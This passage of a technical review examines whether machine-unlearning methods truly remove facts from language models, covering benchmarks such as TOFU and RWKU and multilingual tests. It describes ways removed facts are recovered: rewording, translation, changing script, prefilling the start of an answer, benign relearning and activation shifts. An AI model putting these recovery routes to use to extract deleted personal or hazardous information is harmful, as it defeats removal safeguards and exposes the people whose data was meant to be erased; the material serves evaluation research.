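| OLMo 3 | Set 1 | 94.2 → 58.2 | 89.2 → 88.2 |
| OLMo 3 | Set 2 | 89.2 → 83.6 | 94.2 → 78.4 |
| Llama 3 | Set 1 | 93.7 → 74.1 | 77.6 → 80.0 |
| Llama 3 | Set 2 | 77.6 → 37.9 | 93.7 → 88.8 |

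In three of the four rows, most or all of the effect is limited to the questions used in training. Paul and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress surface patterns instead of the claims themselves. The second row is an exception, because the score fell further on the questions left out of training. Scores on both retain sets also dropped by about six points in that run, so general damage to the model explains some of the fall but probably not all of it.

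The results for medical claims are less clear. NPO with a retain term, trained on the first set, lowered Llama 3's score from 71.9 to 26.7 on that set and from 56.5 to 15.4 on the other. Taken alone, the second drop would suggest that the removal carried over to new questions, but the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, also fell from 64.8% to 47.3%. Scores on two other general tests barely changed, and scores on the retain sets rose. MMLU is multiple-choice, as is part of the forget set, so the training may have disturbed how the model picks a letter more than it disturbed its knowledge. It is hard to tell from these numbers how much medical knowledge the model lost.

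Difficulty also varied by format within this benchmark, with true-or-false and assertion-reason questions easier to unlearn than multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. The objection is therefore partly right, but it cannot explain the first row of the table, where one set of questions lost 36 points and the other set about the same claims lost one.

### The guessing floor in multiple choice

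Ye and colleagues found that refusal tuning had the smallest effect on multiple-choice questions. Their measure is also least fair to removal methods in this format, because a model that has lost a fact can still guess the right answer.

One can correct for this by letting the guessing rate stand in for the missing reference model. With $p$ for the original model's probability, $c$ for the chance rate and $r$ for the reported relative reduction, the corrected reduction is

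$$r_{\text{above chance}} = r \cdot \frac{p}{p - c}.$$

The correction grows as the original model gets closer to guessing. The examples below use four options ($c = 0.25$) and hypothetical starting probabilities. They apply the correction to the 6% for refusal tuning and to the 24.5% that Ye and colleagues report for their own method, ROCR.

| Original probability of the correct option | Refusal tuning, corrected | ROCR, corrected |
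|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 12% | 49% |
| 0.35 | 21% | 86% |

The conclusion still holds for refusal tuning. The 6% would rise to the 58% that the method achieved on direct questions only if the original model had started at 0.28, barely better than guessing, or at 0.56 if there were only two options, again just above chance. Such a low starting point seems unlikely, because the facts are about some of the most famous people in the world and RWKU's questions had passed a check that Llama 3 knew the answers.

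The correction makes refusal tuning look more effective than it was. It treats the chance rate as a floor, which is right only if the model keeps choosing among the options. A model that replied "I don't know" to the multiple-choice question would give the correct letter a probability close to zero, well below the chance rate. Refusal tuning is meant to produce that reply, and the 6% shows that it rarely did so here.

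The floor does matter for a method that leaves the model willing to answer but wrong about the person, because such a method can at best be expected to reduce the model to guessing. ROCR is one such method, so its 24.5% understates what it achieved.

### Making the model read one person as another

In all four formats, the question names the person. Ye and colleagues built ROCR (rank-one concept redirection) around this. They change how the model processes the name, so that "Stephen King" triggers a different, harmless concept, such as another person. The change takes seconds and needs no training.

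It relies on the fact that a layer of the model transforms its activations by multiplying them with matrices of weights. Let $W$ be one such matrix and $k$ the list of numbers that enters it when the model reads "Stephen King". The output $Wk$ carries information about King to later layers. One then records the output $v$ that the model produces at the same place for the substitute. What remains is to find a new matrix that turns $k$ into $v$ and otherwise behaves like the old one. A change with this property has the form

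$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}k},$$

where $u$ is a direction that one can choose. Putting in $k$ gives $W'k = Wk + (v - Wk) = v$, as intended. For any other input $x$, the output shifts in proportion to $u^{\top}x$, so an input at right angles to $u$ passes through unchanged. The added matrix is the product of a single column and a single row, which is what "rank one" means. Choosing $u = k$ gives the smallest possible change to the weights, but other inputs that resemble $k$, perhaps the names of other horror writers, would then shift too. A good choice of $u$ avoids the directions that ordinary text uses most.

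After the change, later layers receive the substitute's information wherever the model reads King's name. If the substitute comes from Ohio, the model should answer the direct question with "Ohio", write it in the blank and spell it letter by letter. This doesn't depend on a trained refusal or on the tokens of the old answer.

The method resembles Eldan and Russinovich's name swapping, but they taught the model the substitution through example text, while ROCR writes it directly into the weights. An earlier result from RWKU also suggests this is a sensible place to intervene. Jin and colleagues found that removal worked better, without harming neighboring facts, when they trained only a few of the earliest layers. They suggest this may be because such training distorts the meaning of keywords related to the target.

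ROCR beat the other methods on most of Ye and colleagues' measures, but on Llama 3 it lowered the probability of the correct answer to multiple-choice questions by only 24.5%. If we apply the correction above with four options, more than half of the model's advantage over guessing remained unless the original model gave the correct option a probability below about 0.49. This is a much better result than refusal tuning's, but the removal is still partial. Part of the reason may be that a multiple-choice question shows the model the correct answer, along with any other clues in the question, so a weak trace of the association could be enough for the model to pick it out.

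A redirected model also behaves differently from one that never learned about King. The reference model might guess Maine or say it does not know, whereas the redirected model may state details of another person's life as King's. For someone who asked a company to delete their data, a chatbot that confidently attributes a stranger's birthplace to them may not be an improvement. The substitution can work only where the model reads the name. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" does not contain King's name, and reverse questions like this one were among the most effective in RWKU at bringing removed facts back.

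## Reworded questions about invented authors

The tests on famous people had no reference model. Maini and colleagues solved this in January 2024 by inventing the people, so that no pretraining data mentioned them. Their dataset, TOFU, has 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors. The reference model is trained on the pairs for every author except the 2, 10 or 20 to be removed.

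GPT-4 wrote the pairs. When it chose the details itself, in a first draft with 50 authors, it gave most of them a birth year in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "shadows" and "tides". Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth date, gender, genre and parents' occupations in advance.

A model that has never seen these authors still scores above zero. In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested the version that removes 20 authors and measured an average answer probability of 0.95 for the original Llama 3.2 model and 0.12 for the reference model. The overlap scores were 0.93 and 0.39. Much of that 0.39 probably comes from answers that repeat the question. For instance, one item asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain day in 1956, and the correct answer repeats the place and date before giving the name, Basil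 Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Some facts are also easy to guess from a name. In *Forget What Comes Next*, the reference model correctly answered questions about an author's gender and birthplace. On this measure, a removal method should therefore lower the overlap to about 0.39 rather than to zero.

### What TOFU's own measures reword

Maini and colleagues use three measures on the forget set, and all three keep the question exactly as it was in training.

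| Measure | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | As trained | As trained |
| Overlap | As trained | The model's own reply, compared with the trained answer |
| Truth ratio | As trained | Reworded |

The truth ratio rewords the answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence the model was taught. For a question $q$, it compares a reworded correct answer $\tilde a$ with five wrong answers $\hat a_i$ that follow a similar sentence pattern:

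$$T = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_\theta(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{p_\theta(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. One question is which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The reworded correct answer gives her primary genre as historical fiction, and a wrong answer gives it as romance. $T$ is low for a model that contains this fact. A model without it assigns the two answers about equal probability, so its $T$ is near 1.

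Maini and colleagues then compare the values of $T$ for the unlearned model and the reference model over the whole forget set. They use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is the "forget quality", and a value below 0.05 means that the two models are clearly distinguishable. For the p-value to be that low, the gap must exceed about 0.30 for the 40 questions about two authors, but only 0.10 for the 400 questions about twenty. Even with two authors, the original study found no forget quality above 0.05 for any of its four methods, which included gradient ascent (GA), gradient difference and refusal tuning.

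A method could pass this test and still fail on a reworded question. Maini and colleagues ask whether removal carries over to other phrasings, and warn that it may change the model's output only around one particular query.

### Changing only the question

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (November 2024), Doshi and Stickland tested methods for removing hazardous knowledge from models. They found that putting five solved examples before a multiple-choice question, or rephrasing it in simple ways, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. The largest increases came from translating the questions, and occurred with one method on one model whose accuracy had fallen to 3% or less. Random guessing would score far higher, so the model had mostly stopped picking an option.

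In *SAUL* (August 2026), Choi, Yang and Park isolated the effect of English wording by having a GPT model write one new version of each TOFU question, with the correct answer unchanged. The instructions required the same meaning and question type (who, what, when), but a different sentence structure and as few shared words as possible. The new version could not copy more than three words in a row, add or drop information, or replace a concept such as "genre" with a related one.

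Choi and colleagues checked the 1,017 reworded questions automatically. The average word overlap with the original was 0.50, and the similarity in meaning, measured by a language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, was 0.93 out of 1. Such a check can miss small but important changes. For example, one original question asks how Hsiao Yun-Hwa identifies in terms of gender, and the new version asks how she "classifies herself", where the word "herself" adds a hint.

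Another AI model, GPT-5.1, judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of forget-set questions that Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) answered correctly. BLUR and PDU are recent removal methods designed to protect the retain set. Choi and colleagues chose the settings for the methods they tuned on the original questions and did not adjust them for the new ones.

| Authors removed | Method | Original wording | New wording |
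|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 82.5 | 50.0 |
| 2 | BLUR | 36.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | PDU | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| 20 | None | 84.5 | 67.0 |
| 20 | BLUR | 28.8 | 27.0 |
| 20 | PDU | 0.9 | 1.3 |

When used to remove two authors, BLUR cut the score on the original wording by more than half but barely changed the score on the new wording. The model then answered more of the reworded questions than of the original ones, although it had scored lower on the reworded questions before removal. PDU left a tenth of the original model's score on the original wording and almost three quarters on the new wording.

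With twenty authors, neither method leaked in this way. Choi and colleagues do not explain the difference. A larger forget set means more training steps and more varied questions, but that cannot fully explain it, because with ten authors the model still answered 59% of the reworded questions after PDU, compared with 61.5% before removal. So leakage on reworded questions seems to depend on the particular run as well as the method.

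Their own method, SAUL, stops raising the loss on the forget set once it passes a chosen threshold. Models treated with SAUL gave almost no correct answers in either wording, with 1.5% correct on the reworded questions about two authors. Several simpler methods did about as well. However, Choi and colleagues tuned most of the methods until the overlap on the forget set was around 0.03, far below the 0.39 that Yu and colleagues measured for a reference model (a larger one, with more authors removed). One of the simpler methods answered the question about the author from Kuwait City by repeating the word "experience". SAUL gave a fluent answer with an invented name, which is much closer to what a reference model would do.

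Yu and colleagues also tried reworded questions and prompts designed to extract the answer. After negative preference optimization (NPO), no reply matched exactly, but the average overlap was 0.268, which they interpret as a sign of partial recovery. However, that overlap could come entirely from words repeated from the question, since their reference model had an overlap of 0.39 on the standard questions even though it had no information about the invented authors.

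### Bringing back names with questions about other people

The wording of the forget set also affects how easily a removed fact returns in later training. Yoon, Hong and colleagues studied this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (February 2026). Researchers already knew that a little harmless fine-tuning after removal could bring facts back, and they usually attributed this to the new text covering the same topic. Yoon and colleagues point out that in an earlier comparison, the more relevant texts had also received more training steps. When they gave every text the same number of steps, the more relevant texts lost most of their advantage at bringing facts back.

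They then compared the effect of further training on the same topic with that of further training on the same sentence pattern. They removed ten TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B-chat and tested only the questions that ask for an author's full name. They trained one copy of the model on other facts about the same ten authors, such as their birthplaces and awards. They trained another copy on name questions that had the same sentence pattern as the test questions but were about authors in the retain set, such as one born in Taipei.

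To measure how alike two sentences are, they count the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, $d$, and divide by the length of the longer sentence:

$$\text{similarity}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

The phrases "born in Oslo" and "born in Rome" differ in four of their twelve characters, so their similarity is 0.67. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the name questions about other authors and 0.23 for the other facts about the same authors. This measure doesn't account for grammar, but two others based on parts of speech and sentence structure ranked the two sets the same way.

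The table shows how often the model gave the exact name it was supposed to have lost.

| Further training steps | Other facts, same authors | Name questions, other authors |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

The percentages are based on only ten authors, but the contrast is large, and it also appeared with NPO and with Phi-1.5, a smaller model. The zeros are surprising because the other facts contain the authors' names. For example, one training pair states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but the model did not give his name when asked which author was born there.

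Yoon and colleagues ran the same further training on a reference model, and it never produced a name from either set. The questions about other authors' names therefore cannot have taught the missing names, so the model that went through the removal must have kept them.

### Why the sentence pattern matters

An answer such as "The author's full name is Hina Ameen" consists mostly of words that recur in many answers, followed by the name. GA makes all of these words less probable, and it lowers the recurring ones again for every author in the forget set. Yoon and colleagues found that the ratio of the loss on the recurring words to the loss on the names rose steadily during removal, so the model was mainly losing the ability to begin the answer. Training on name questions about other people restores that ability, and the model then gives the old names again.

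They tested this directly, without further training, by supplying the start of the answer up to the word "is". The model then completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time, even at stages of removal where it rarely gave the name from the question alone. A user who can write the first words of the reply can therefore get around the removal with very little effort.

Refusal tuning has a similar weakness. In a test by Yu and colleagues, a refusal-tuned model's replies overlapped little with the correct answers, yet the model still gave those answers an average length-corrected probability of 0.79. Their reference model scored 0.12 and the original 0.95, so the residual access was about 0.81. This can happen when refusal tuning makes only the start of the answer unlikely. If the first token of a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.01 and the other 19 tokens have a probability of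 1, the length-corrected value is $0.01^{1/20} \approx 0.79$. In the relearning experiments, too, the names came back faster and more completely after refusal tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO) than after GA and NPO.

In a second experiment, Yoon and colleagues removed Harry Potter trivia from Llama-2-7B and then trained the model further. Training on trivia about other fictional worlds, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday, brought its scores back to around their original level. Training on paragraphs about Harry Potter hardly helped, even though they answered half of the test questions at least in part. The further training may therefore have only taught the model to answer test questions again. Because the paragraphs were prose and the trivia came as question-answer pairs, the format may matter more here than the sentence pattern.

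In a third experiment, the removed text was a biochemistry article, and the test consisted of questions about it. Yoon and colleagues took sentences from the article and replaced the key terms with nonsensical ones, such as "caravans" for "enzymes". Training on these sentences restored much more of the knowledge than training on nonsense questions that resembled the test. Similarity to the removed text therefore mattered more than similarity to the test questions.

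### Rewording the forget set before removal

If removal mostly suppresses a repeated sentence pattern, one remedy is to vary the pattern before removal. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the forget-set questions in varied forms while keeping the answers the same, a step they call syntactic diversification. The question about the author from Kuwait City became a remark that someone born there on that date would later be a known author, followed by "do you know who it was?" They discarded versions that changed the meaning or were too similar to each other.

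This lowered the similarity between the forget set and the name questions about other authors from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of GA on the varied questions, further training on those name questions no longer brought back any of the removed names. Supplying the start of the answer brought back 30% of the names after 25 steps of removal and none after that.

The varied questions also did less damage, since the names disappeared after fewer steps. The average score on the retain set was 0.31, compared with 0.16 for the usual forget set, and the score on real authors was 0.49, compared with 0.40. But the model still lost most of what it knew about the authors it was supposed to keep. Its overlap on the retain set was only 0.41, close to the 0.36 that Maini and colleagues had measured for a Llama-2-7B never trained on TOFU. General damage alone can't explain why the names didn't return, however,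 because they did return in the model trained on the usual forget set, which was even more damaged.

Yoon and colleagues scored the result on TOFU's original name questions, not on a separate set of unseen paraphrases. Their examples suggest that the varied questions replaced the originals in the removal. If so, the original wording was held out, but it is only one wording, and Skow and colleagues have since compared 25 kinds of wording.

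An earlier study with a different purpose provides better evidence on this point. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned three models on facts about invented people, then ran removals with either one new wording of each fact or several. They tested both approaches on wordings that neither the fine-tuning nor the removal had used. For the removals, they used GA and task vectors. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to memorize the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

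Wu and colleagues score a removal by increasing its strength step by step and plotting the model's remaining knowledge of the retain set against its remaining knowledge of the forget set, each as a share of its starting value. The area under this curve is 0.5 if both kinds of knowledge fall at the same rate and 1 if only knowledge of the forget set is lost. In 15 of 16 comparisons, removal with several wordings scored at least as well as removal with one. The gains ranged from 0 to 0.10, and most were 0.05 or less. Varying the wording in the forget set therefore seems to help modestly on held-out wordings.

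### Teaching the fact in several wordings

Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the way a model first learns a fact affects how well the fact can later be removed. They taught some models each fact in one wording and others each fact in three wordings. They used an extended version of TOFU and 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 invented people. For example, "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" also appears as "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry".

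Training a model on a TOFU fact in one wording barely teaches it the fact in other wordings. Llama-2-7B gave the trained answers an average probability of 0.99, but only 0.12 when the question and answer were reworded. Training on three wordings raised the probability for reworded pairs to 0.16, and for the family facts from 0.47 to 0.68. This helps explain why the original model in Choi and colleagues' experiment lost so many points on reworded questions before any removal. Real facts that appear in thousands of documents come in many wordings, so TOFU probably understates how much a rewording can recover from a pretrained model.

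Wu and colleagues tested this remedy on held-out wordings, and teaching in three wordings led to equal or better removal in 44 of 48 comparisons. On the wordings used in teaching, the figure was 39 of 48. The count of 44 is somewhat flattering, because half of the comparisons use a second score that doesn't adjust for how well the model knew the facts to begin with. If the original model gives held-out wordings an average probability of $s$, even a perfect removal can reach only about

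$$\frac{1 + s^2}{2}$$

on this score. For TOFU, that is 0.507 with one wording and 0.513 with three. The reported scores of 0.50 and 0.51 therefore reveal almost nothing about the removal itself.

The adjusted score is more informative. On TOFU, it rose by 0.04 to 0.06 in five of six comparisons and fell by 0.03 in the sixth. For the family facts, it rose by up to 0.10 with Gemma 2 but fell in half of the comparisons with Llama 3. Teaching the facts in several wordings probably makes removal a little more selective, but the effect depends on the model.

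Mixing facts together in one text had a clearer effect. When Wu and colleagues taught the family facts as short biographies and then tried to remove some facts from each, most of the adjusted scores were close to 0.5, so the model lost facts it should have kept almost as fast as those being removed. Scores rose by about 0.1 when each fact had its own sentence within the biography, and usually by less when the removal covered everything about a person. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers identify which facts are likely to need deleting before training and rewrite the text accordingly, but they acknowledge that many requests arrive only after a model is in use.

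## One fact queried in 174 languages and 25 wordings

Wu and colleagues changed only the English wording of a fact. In September 2026, Skow and colleagues published the Cross-Lingual Unlearning Tensor, a test that varies the language, script and wording. They built it mainly by translating TOFU into 174 combinations of language and script. Traditional and Simplified Chinese, for example, count as two. Every fine-tuned model in the test has a reference model, which the 2024 tests in Spanish, French and Russian lacked, so residual access can be calculated for each language.

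### Four languages for one fact

A question about a removed fact can involve up to four languages: the one in which the model learned the fact, the one used to remove it (the source language), the one in which the question is asked, and the one in which it is answered. Most tests change the question and answer languages together, but Skow and colleagues control all four separately. For example, they can teach a model facts in Spanish, remove them in Spanish, ask about them in Hindi, and score either the Spanish or the Hindi answer. They can do this because they supply the correct answer and measure its length-corrected probability, so the answer's language doesn't depend on the model.

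They taught the TOFU authors to three small multilingual models, Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, separately in each of 27 languages, which produced 81 models. They then removed twenty of the authors from each model, in the language it was taught in, with three methods: gradient difference, RMU and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model's probabilities with the original model's.

Teaching the models a fact in one language gave them some access to it in others, but mainly when the answer was still in the original language. On average, the correct answer's probability rose by 0.82 when the question and answer were both in that language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both were in another language. Llama gained meaningful access through both question and answer in only about 30% of the other languages, compared with 65% for the other two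 models, so there was little to remove in the remaining languages.

The removal methods also work at different speeds, which can distort a comparison. Suppose one method has removed 70% of the access in English and 50% in Spanish, and another has removed 99% in English and 60% in Spanish. The second may have removed more in Spanish only because it ran for longer, not because its removal carries over better from English. A method that has barely started will also appear to do little damage to performance on the retain set.

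Skow and colleagues therefore compare methods only after equal forgetting in the source languages, a rule they call matched source forgetting. They save the model at short intervals during removal and calculate the share of access removed, $1 - R$, in each source language. They use the first saved model in which this share averages at least 95% across the source languages and is at least 90% in each. Any difference between methods in the other languages then reflects how far the removal spread, since every method has removed about the same share of access in the source languages.

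### What one removal leaves in the other languages

The table shows the average percentage removed, followed by two measures of how uneven the removal was when both question and answer were in another language.

| Method | Source language | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
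| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| Gradient difference | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |

RMU reached 90% removal in only 18% of the languages other than the source language, and three quarters of the access remained in the worst one. A developer who tested only in the source language would wrongly conclude that the removal was complete. The worst language was often a major one. It was Russian in 27 of the 70 models that Skow and colleagues could compare, and English in another ten.

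Translating only the question recovered little with any of the methods. For SimNPO and RMU, most of the leak appeared when the answer changed language too. The spelling task in Ye and colleagues' experiments suggests why. SimNPO lowers the probability of particular answer words, and RMU scrambles the activations on forget-set text. A translated answer consists of different words, so both methods may affect it less.

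Gradient difference has an average above 100% because in many languages it pushed the correct answer below the reference model's probability. The percentage also grows quickly where the original model had only a small advantage. If the original probability is 0.14 and the reference probability 0.08, a fall to 0.04 counts as

$$\frac{0.14 - 0.04}{0.14 - 0.08} = 167\%.$$

Averaging this with a language where the method removed only 54% gives 110%, even though that language kept almost half its access. The last two columns are therefore more useful than the mean. Gradient difference leaked least of the three methods, but 29% of the other languages still fell short of 90% removal, and all the other languages ended up at or below the reference in only 12 of the 70 models.

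### Hindi in two scripts

A removed fact can return when only the script of the question changes. In one example, Skow and colleagues ask a model in Hindi which genre the invented author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in. Hindi is normally written in the Devanagari script but can also be written in Latin letters. They removed the fact using romanized questions with answers in Devanagari. This lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was romanized, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari.

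Both cases have the same language, meaning and expected answer. The model did know the fact better in Devanagari to begin with, and the second drop looks somewhat larger in log-odds, which stretch out differences between probabilities near 1. Even then, it is far smaller than the first.

Skow and colleagues found the same pattern in tests on 318 facts. They ran 16 removals covering two model families, two removal methods (SimNPO and RMU) and both scripts, and measured how much each removal raised the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. The rise was 6.05 larger for SimNPO and 8.26 larger for RMU when removal and test used the same script than when they used different ones. Removal with Devanagari questions also left the facts largely retrievable with romanized ones. Skow and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress particular forms of the question instead of its meaning.

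Lizzo and Heck (2026) found the opposite in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*. Their method, UNLEARN, finds the directions in weight space that encode the facts to be removed, separates them from directions that other tasks need, and projects them out. They judge the result by TOFU's forget quality and count anything above 0.1 as success. On the multilingual model Aya-23, removal in romanized Hindi scored 0.178 when tested in Devanagari, almost as high as the 0.194 for removal in Devanagari. Removal in Devanagari scored 0.156 when tested in romanized Hindi, compared with 0.210 for removal in romanized Hindi.

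The two studies used different models, methods and measures, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. Based on the designs, I would guess the method, since UNLEARN doesn't train on the wording of a question to lower an answer's probability. But forget quality compares whole distributions of scores, so a model can pass that test while still giving some answers a high probability.

### Which wordings leave the most access

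For the wording tests, GPT-5.4 reworded TOFU's 4,000 questions using a linguistic typology of 25 paraphrase types. One type leaves the wording unchanged and serves as a control. Others swap in a synonym, turn an active sentence into a passive one or reorder the words. Since few questions allow every type, each has about 13 versions.

Skow and colleagues ranked nine of the types after removal with SimNPO in English. They compared two types at a time on the same question, and the winner was the wording that gave the correct answer a higher probability. The table shows the share of wins for the top three types and the bottom two.

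| Type of change | Wins before removal | Wins after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verb (such as "can" or "might") | 77.7% | 67.6% |
| Subordination (moving information into or out of a clause) | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| Sentence modality (such as a command instead of a question) | 53.7% | 58.1% |
| Active or passive voice | 38.8% | 43.0% |
| Word order | 37.6% | 41.7% |

Rewordings that changed a modal verb left the most access in all three model families. However, their lead was even larger before the removal, so they may have been easier to answer anyway, and only 28 questions had one. By contrast, the share of wins for subordination and sentence modality rose after the removal, which means that the removal affected them less than the average rewording they were compared with.

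One example shows how much access can remain after removal, which a share of wins doesn't measure. The model still assigned the correct name a probability of 0.827 when given the command "Tell me the full name of the author born in Baku", followed by a date. When a question put the date before the city, the probability was 0.621. Skow and colleagues observe that the stronger types of rewording often change how someone requests the information. Synonyms ranked in the middle, so a test that only swaps words would probably miss some of the remaining access.

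### Whether forgetting spreads between languages

Several other studies from 2026 removed facts in one language and asked about them in another, and their conclusions differ. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5 the TOFU authors in one of five languages and then removed two authors in each of the five languages in turn. They mainly used DPO, with refusals as the preferred answers. A second model judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

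The table shows the score, from 0 to 100, in the language of teaching before removal, and the change after removal in each language.

| Taught and asked in | Before | Removed in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
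| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Removal worked well in the language the model was taught in, but removal in other languages had uneven effects. Between English and German, which share a script and a language family, removal in one lowered the score of the model taught in the other. The score of the model taught in Chinese did not fall after removal in any other language. Removal in English lowered the Turkish model's score by 55 points, but removal in Turkish lowered the English model's score by only 16.

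Xiang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining coverage, and think forgetting spreads more strongly from the languages with a lot of training text, English and Chinese. The table supports this for English but hardly for Chinese, which had a smaller effect than German on every other language.

Lizzo and Heck also found that forgetting spread better from English than to it. With UNLEARN on Llama 3, removal in English scored 0.040 on Hindi questions, while removal in Hindi scored 0.002 on English questions. Both count as failures by their threshold. Between English and Spanish, UNLEARN succeeded in both directions. Lizzo and Heck report that most other methods fail across languages, but those methods also failed the test in English alone, so their failures across languages are weak evidence about whether forgetting spreads.

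Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, conclude that removing facts in one language mostly affects answers in that language. They taught the model Aya-Expanse the TOFU facts in ten languages at once, then removed the facts about two authors in one language. After removal in English, the model gave a made-up prize when asked in English what Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had won, but gave the correct answer, the Prix Goncourt, when asked in French. After removal in French, it failed in both languages, but its French reply was only a repeated fragment of the name, so general damage to the model may explain part of this.

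Some of their asymmetries are the reverse of those Xiang and colleagues found. With one form of gradient difference, removal in English left Russian answers with 38% of their original probability, while removal in Russian left English answers with 20%. Removal in Farsi left Arabic answers with 31%, but removal in Arabic barely affected Farsi. With drops this large, the conclusion that removal affects only one language can hold only on average. Farashah and colleagues found that forgetting spread better between languages with similar syntax. The correlation with syntactic distance was between 0.35 and 0.40, depending on the method, and similarity in sound mattered less.

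The way the models learned the facts probably explains much of the disagreement. A model taught a fact only in Spanish can answer in Hindi only by drawing on what it learned in Spanish, so removal in Spanish should affect both. A model taught the fact in ten languages may store it separately for each. Skow and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In models taught in one language, SimNPO removed an average of 82% of the access to the facts in other languages. In models taught in six languages, removal in one left between 72% and 88% of the access in the other five.

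Among real facts, Stephen King's birthplace resembles the second case because it appears on web pages in dozens of languages. A fact about a private person mentioned on a single page is closer to the first.

Farashah and colleagues did find one kind of removal that spread widely. After they trained the model in English to answer "Unknown" instead of choosing a nationality that fits a stereotype, it gave fewer stereotyped answers in all ten languages. However, the test was multiple choice with "Unknown" among the options. The model may have kept the stereotype and only learned to pick that option, a habit that carries over easily between languages.

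### A shared representation behind the languages

The model taught in Turkish answered only 11% of the English questions correctly, yet removing the facts with those English questions lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. To explain this, Xiang and colleagues propose that the model translates a question in any language into a largely shared internal representation, retrieves the fact there, and then uses its last layers to put the result into words of a particular language. If so, an English question can reach the fact even when the model fails to put the answer into English, and removal in English can then interfere with the Turkish answer.

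To test this, Xiang and colleagues asked questions in one language and told the model to reply in the language it had been taught in. The model taught in English gained 61 points on German questions when it could answer in English, so it had understood the questions and found the facts. They then compared these gains with how much forgetting spread between each pair of languages. Pairs with larger gains also tended to show more forgetting, with a Pearson correlation of 0.50 and a rank correlation of 0.60. The Pearson correlation accounts for a quarter of the variation, so the shared representation is only part of the explanation.

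The same question in two languages produced similar activations in the early and middle layers, and the removal hardly changed this. The differences appeared mostly in the late layers, where the model prepares its output. This suggests that the removal blocked the answer at the output stage.

If so, researchers should be able to lift the block without teaching the model anything. Xiang and colleagues ran a second removal, on facts about other authors, and recorded how it shifted the activations. They then subtracted this shift from the first unlearned model's activations as it answered. This restored more than half of the lost English score in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma 2, and part of the loss in other languages. Random shifts of the same size restored much less. The recovered facts cannot have come from the shift, because the second removal did not involve the authors targeted in the first.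 However, the percentages are upper limits, because the researchers tuned the strength of the shift on the removed facts themselves.

Lizzo and Heck tested the same idea by changing the weights. They split the directions that UNLEARN finds into a part shared by all languages and a remainder for each language. Projecting out the shared part removed the facts in every language, while projecting out one language's remainder removed them mainly in that language. By this account, the model stores a fact as a shared part plus smaller parts specific to each language, and a method that removes only one of these parts leaves the others usable.

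### Counting facts that survive in another language

Separate scores for each language can hide this problem. If a model fails half the questions in English and half in German, it may have lost the same facts in both languages, or it may still give every fact in one of the two. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, therefore introduced the Knowledge Persistence Score. For a base language $l_1$ and a comparison language $l_2$, they calculate

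$$ps(l_1, l_2) = \frac{\text{removed facts that the model fails in } l_1 \text{ but answers in } l_2}{\text{removed facts that the model fails in } l_1}.$$

The score for $l_1$ is the average over all comparison languages. If the model fails to give 80 facts in English but still gives 12 of them in Spanish, the value for that pair is 0.15.

Hwang and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, then removed some of those facts in all eight. Neither step used Spanish or Afrikaans. The table shows the score after NPO, averaged over the eight base languages.

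| Share of facts removed | Other trained languages | Spanish and Afrikaans |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3% | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 0.15 |

With a 3% forget set, more than a third of the facts that failed in one language survived in another, even though the removal covered all eight. English had the lowest scores, at 0.17 or less. The model probably knew the facts best in English, so a fact that fails in English is usually missing in the other languages too. A failed English question therefore gives an auditor stronger evidence of removal than a failed Tamil one.

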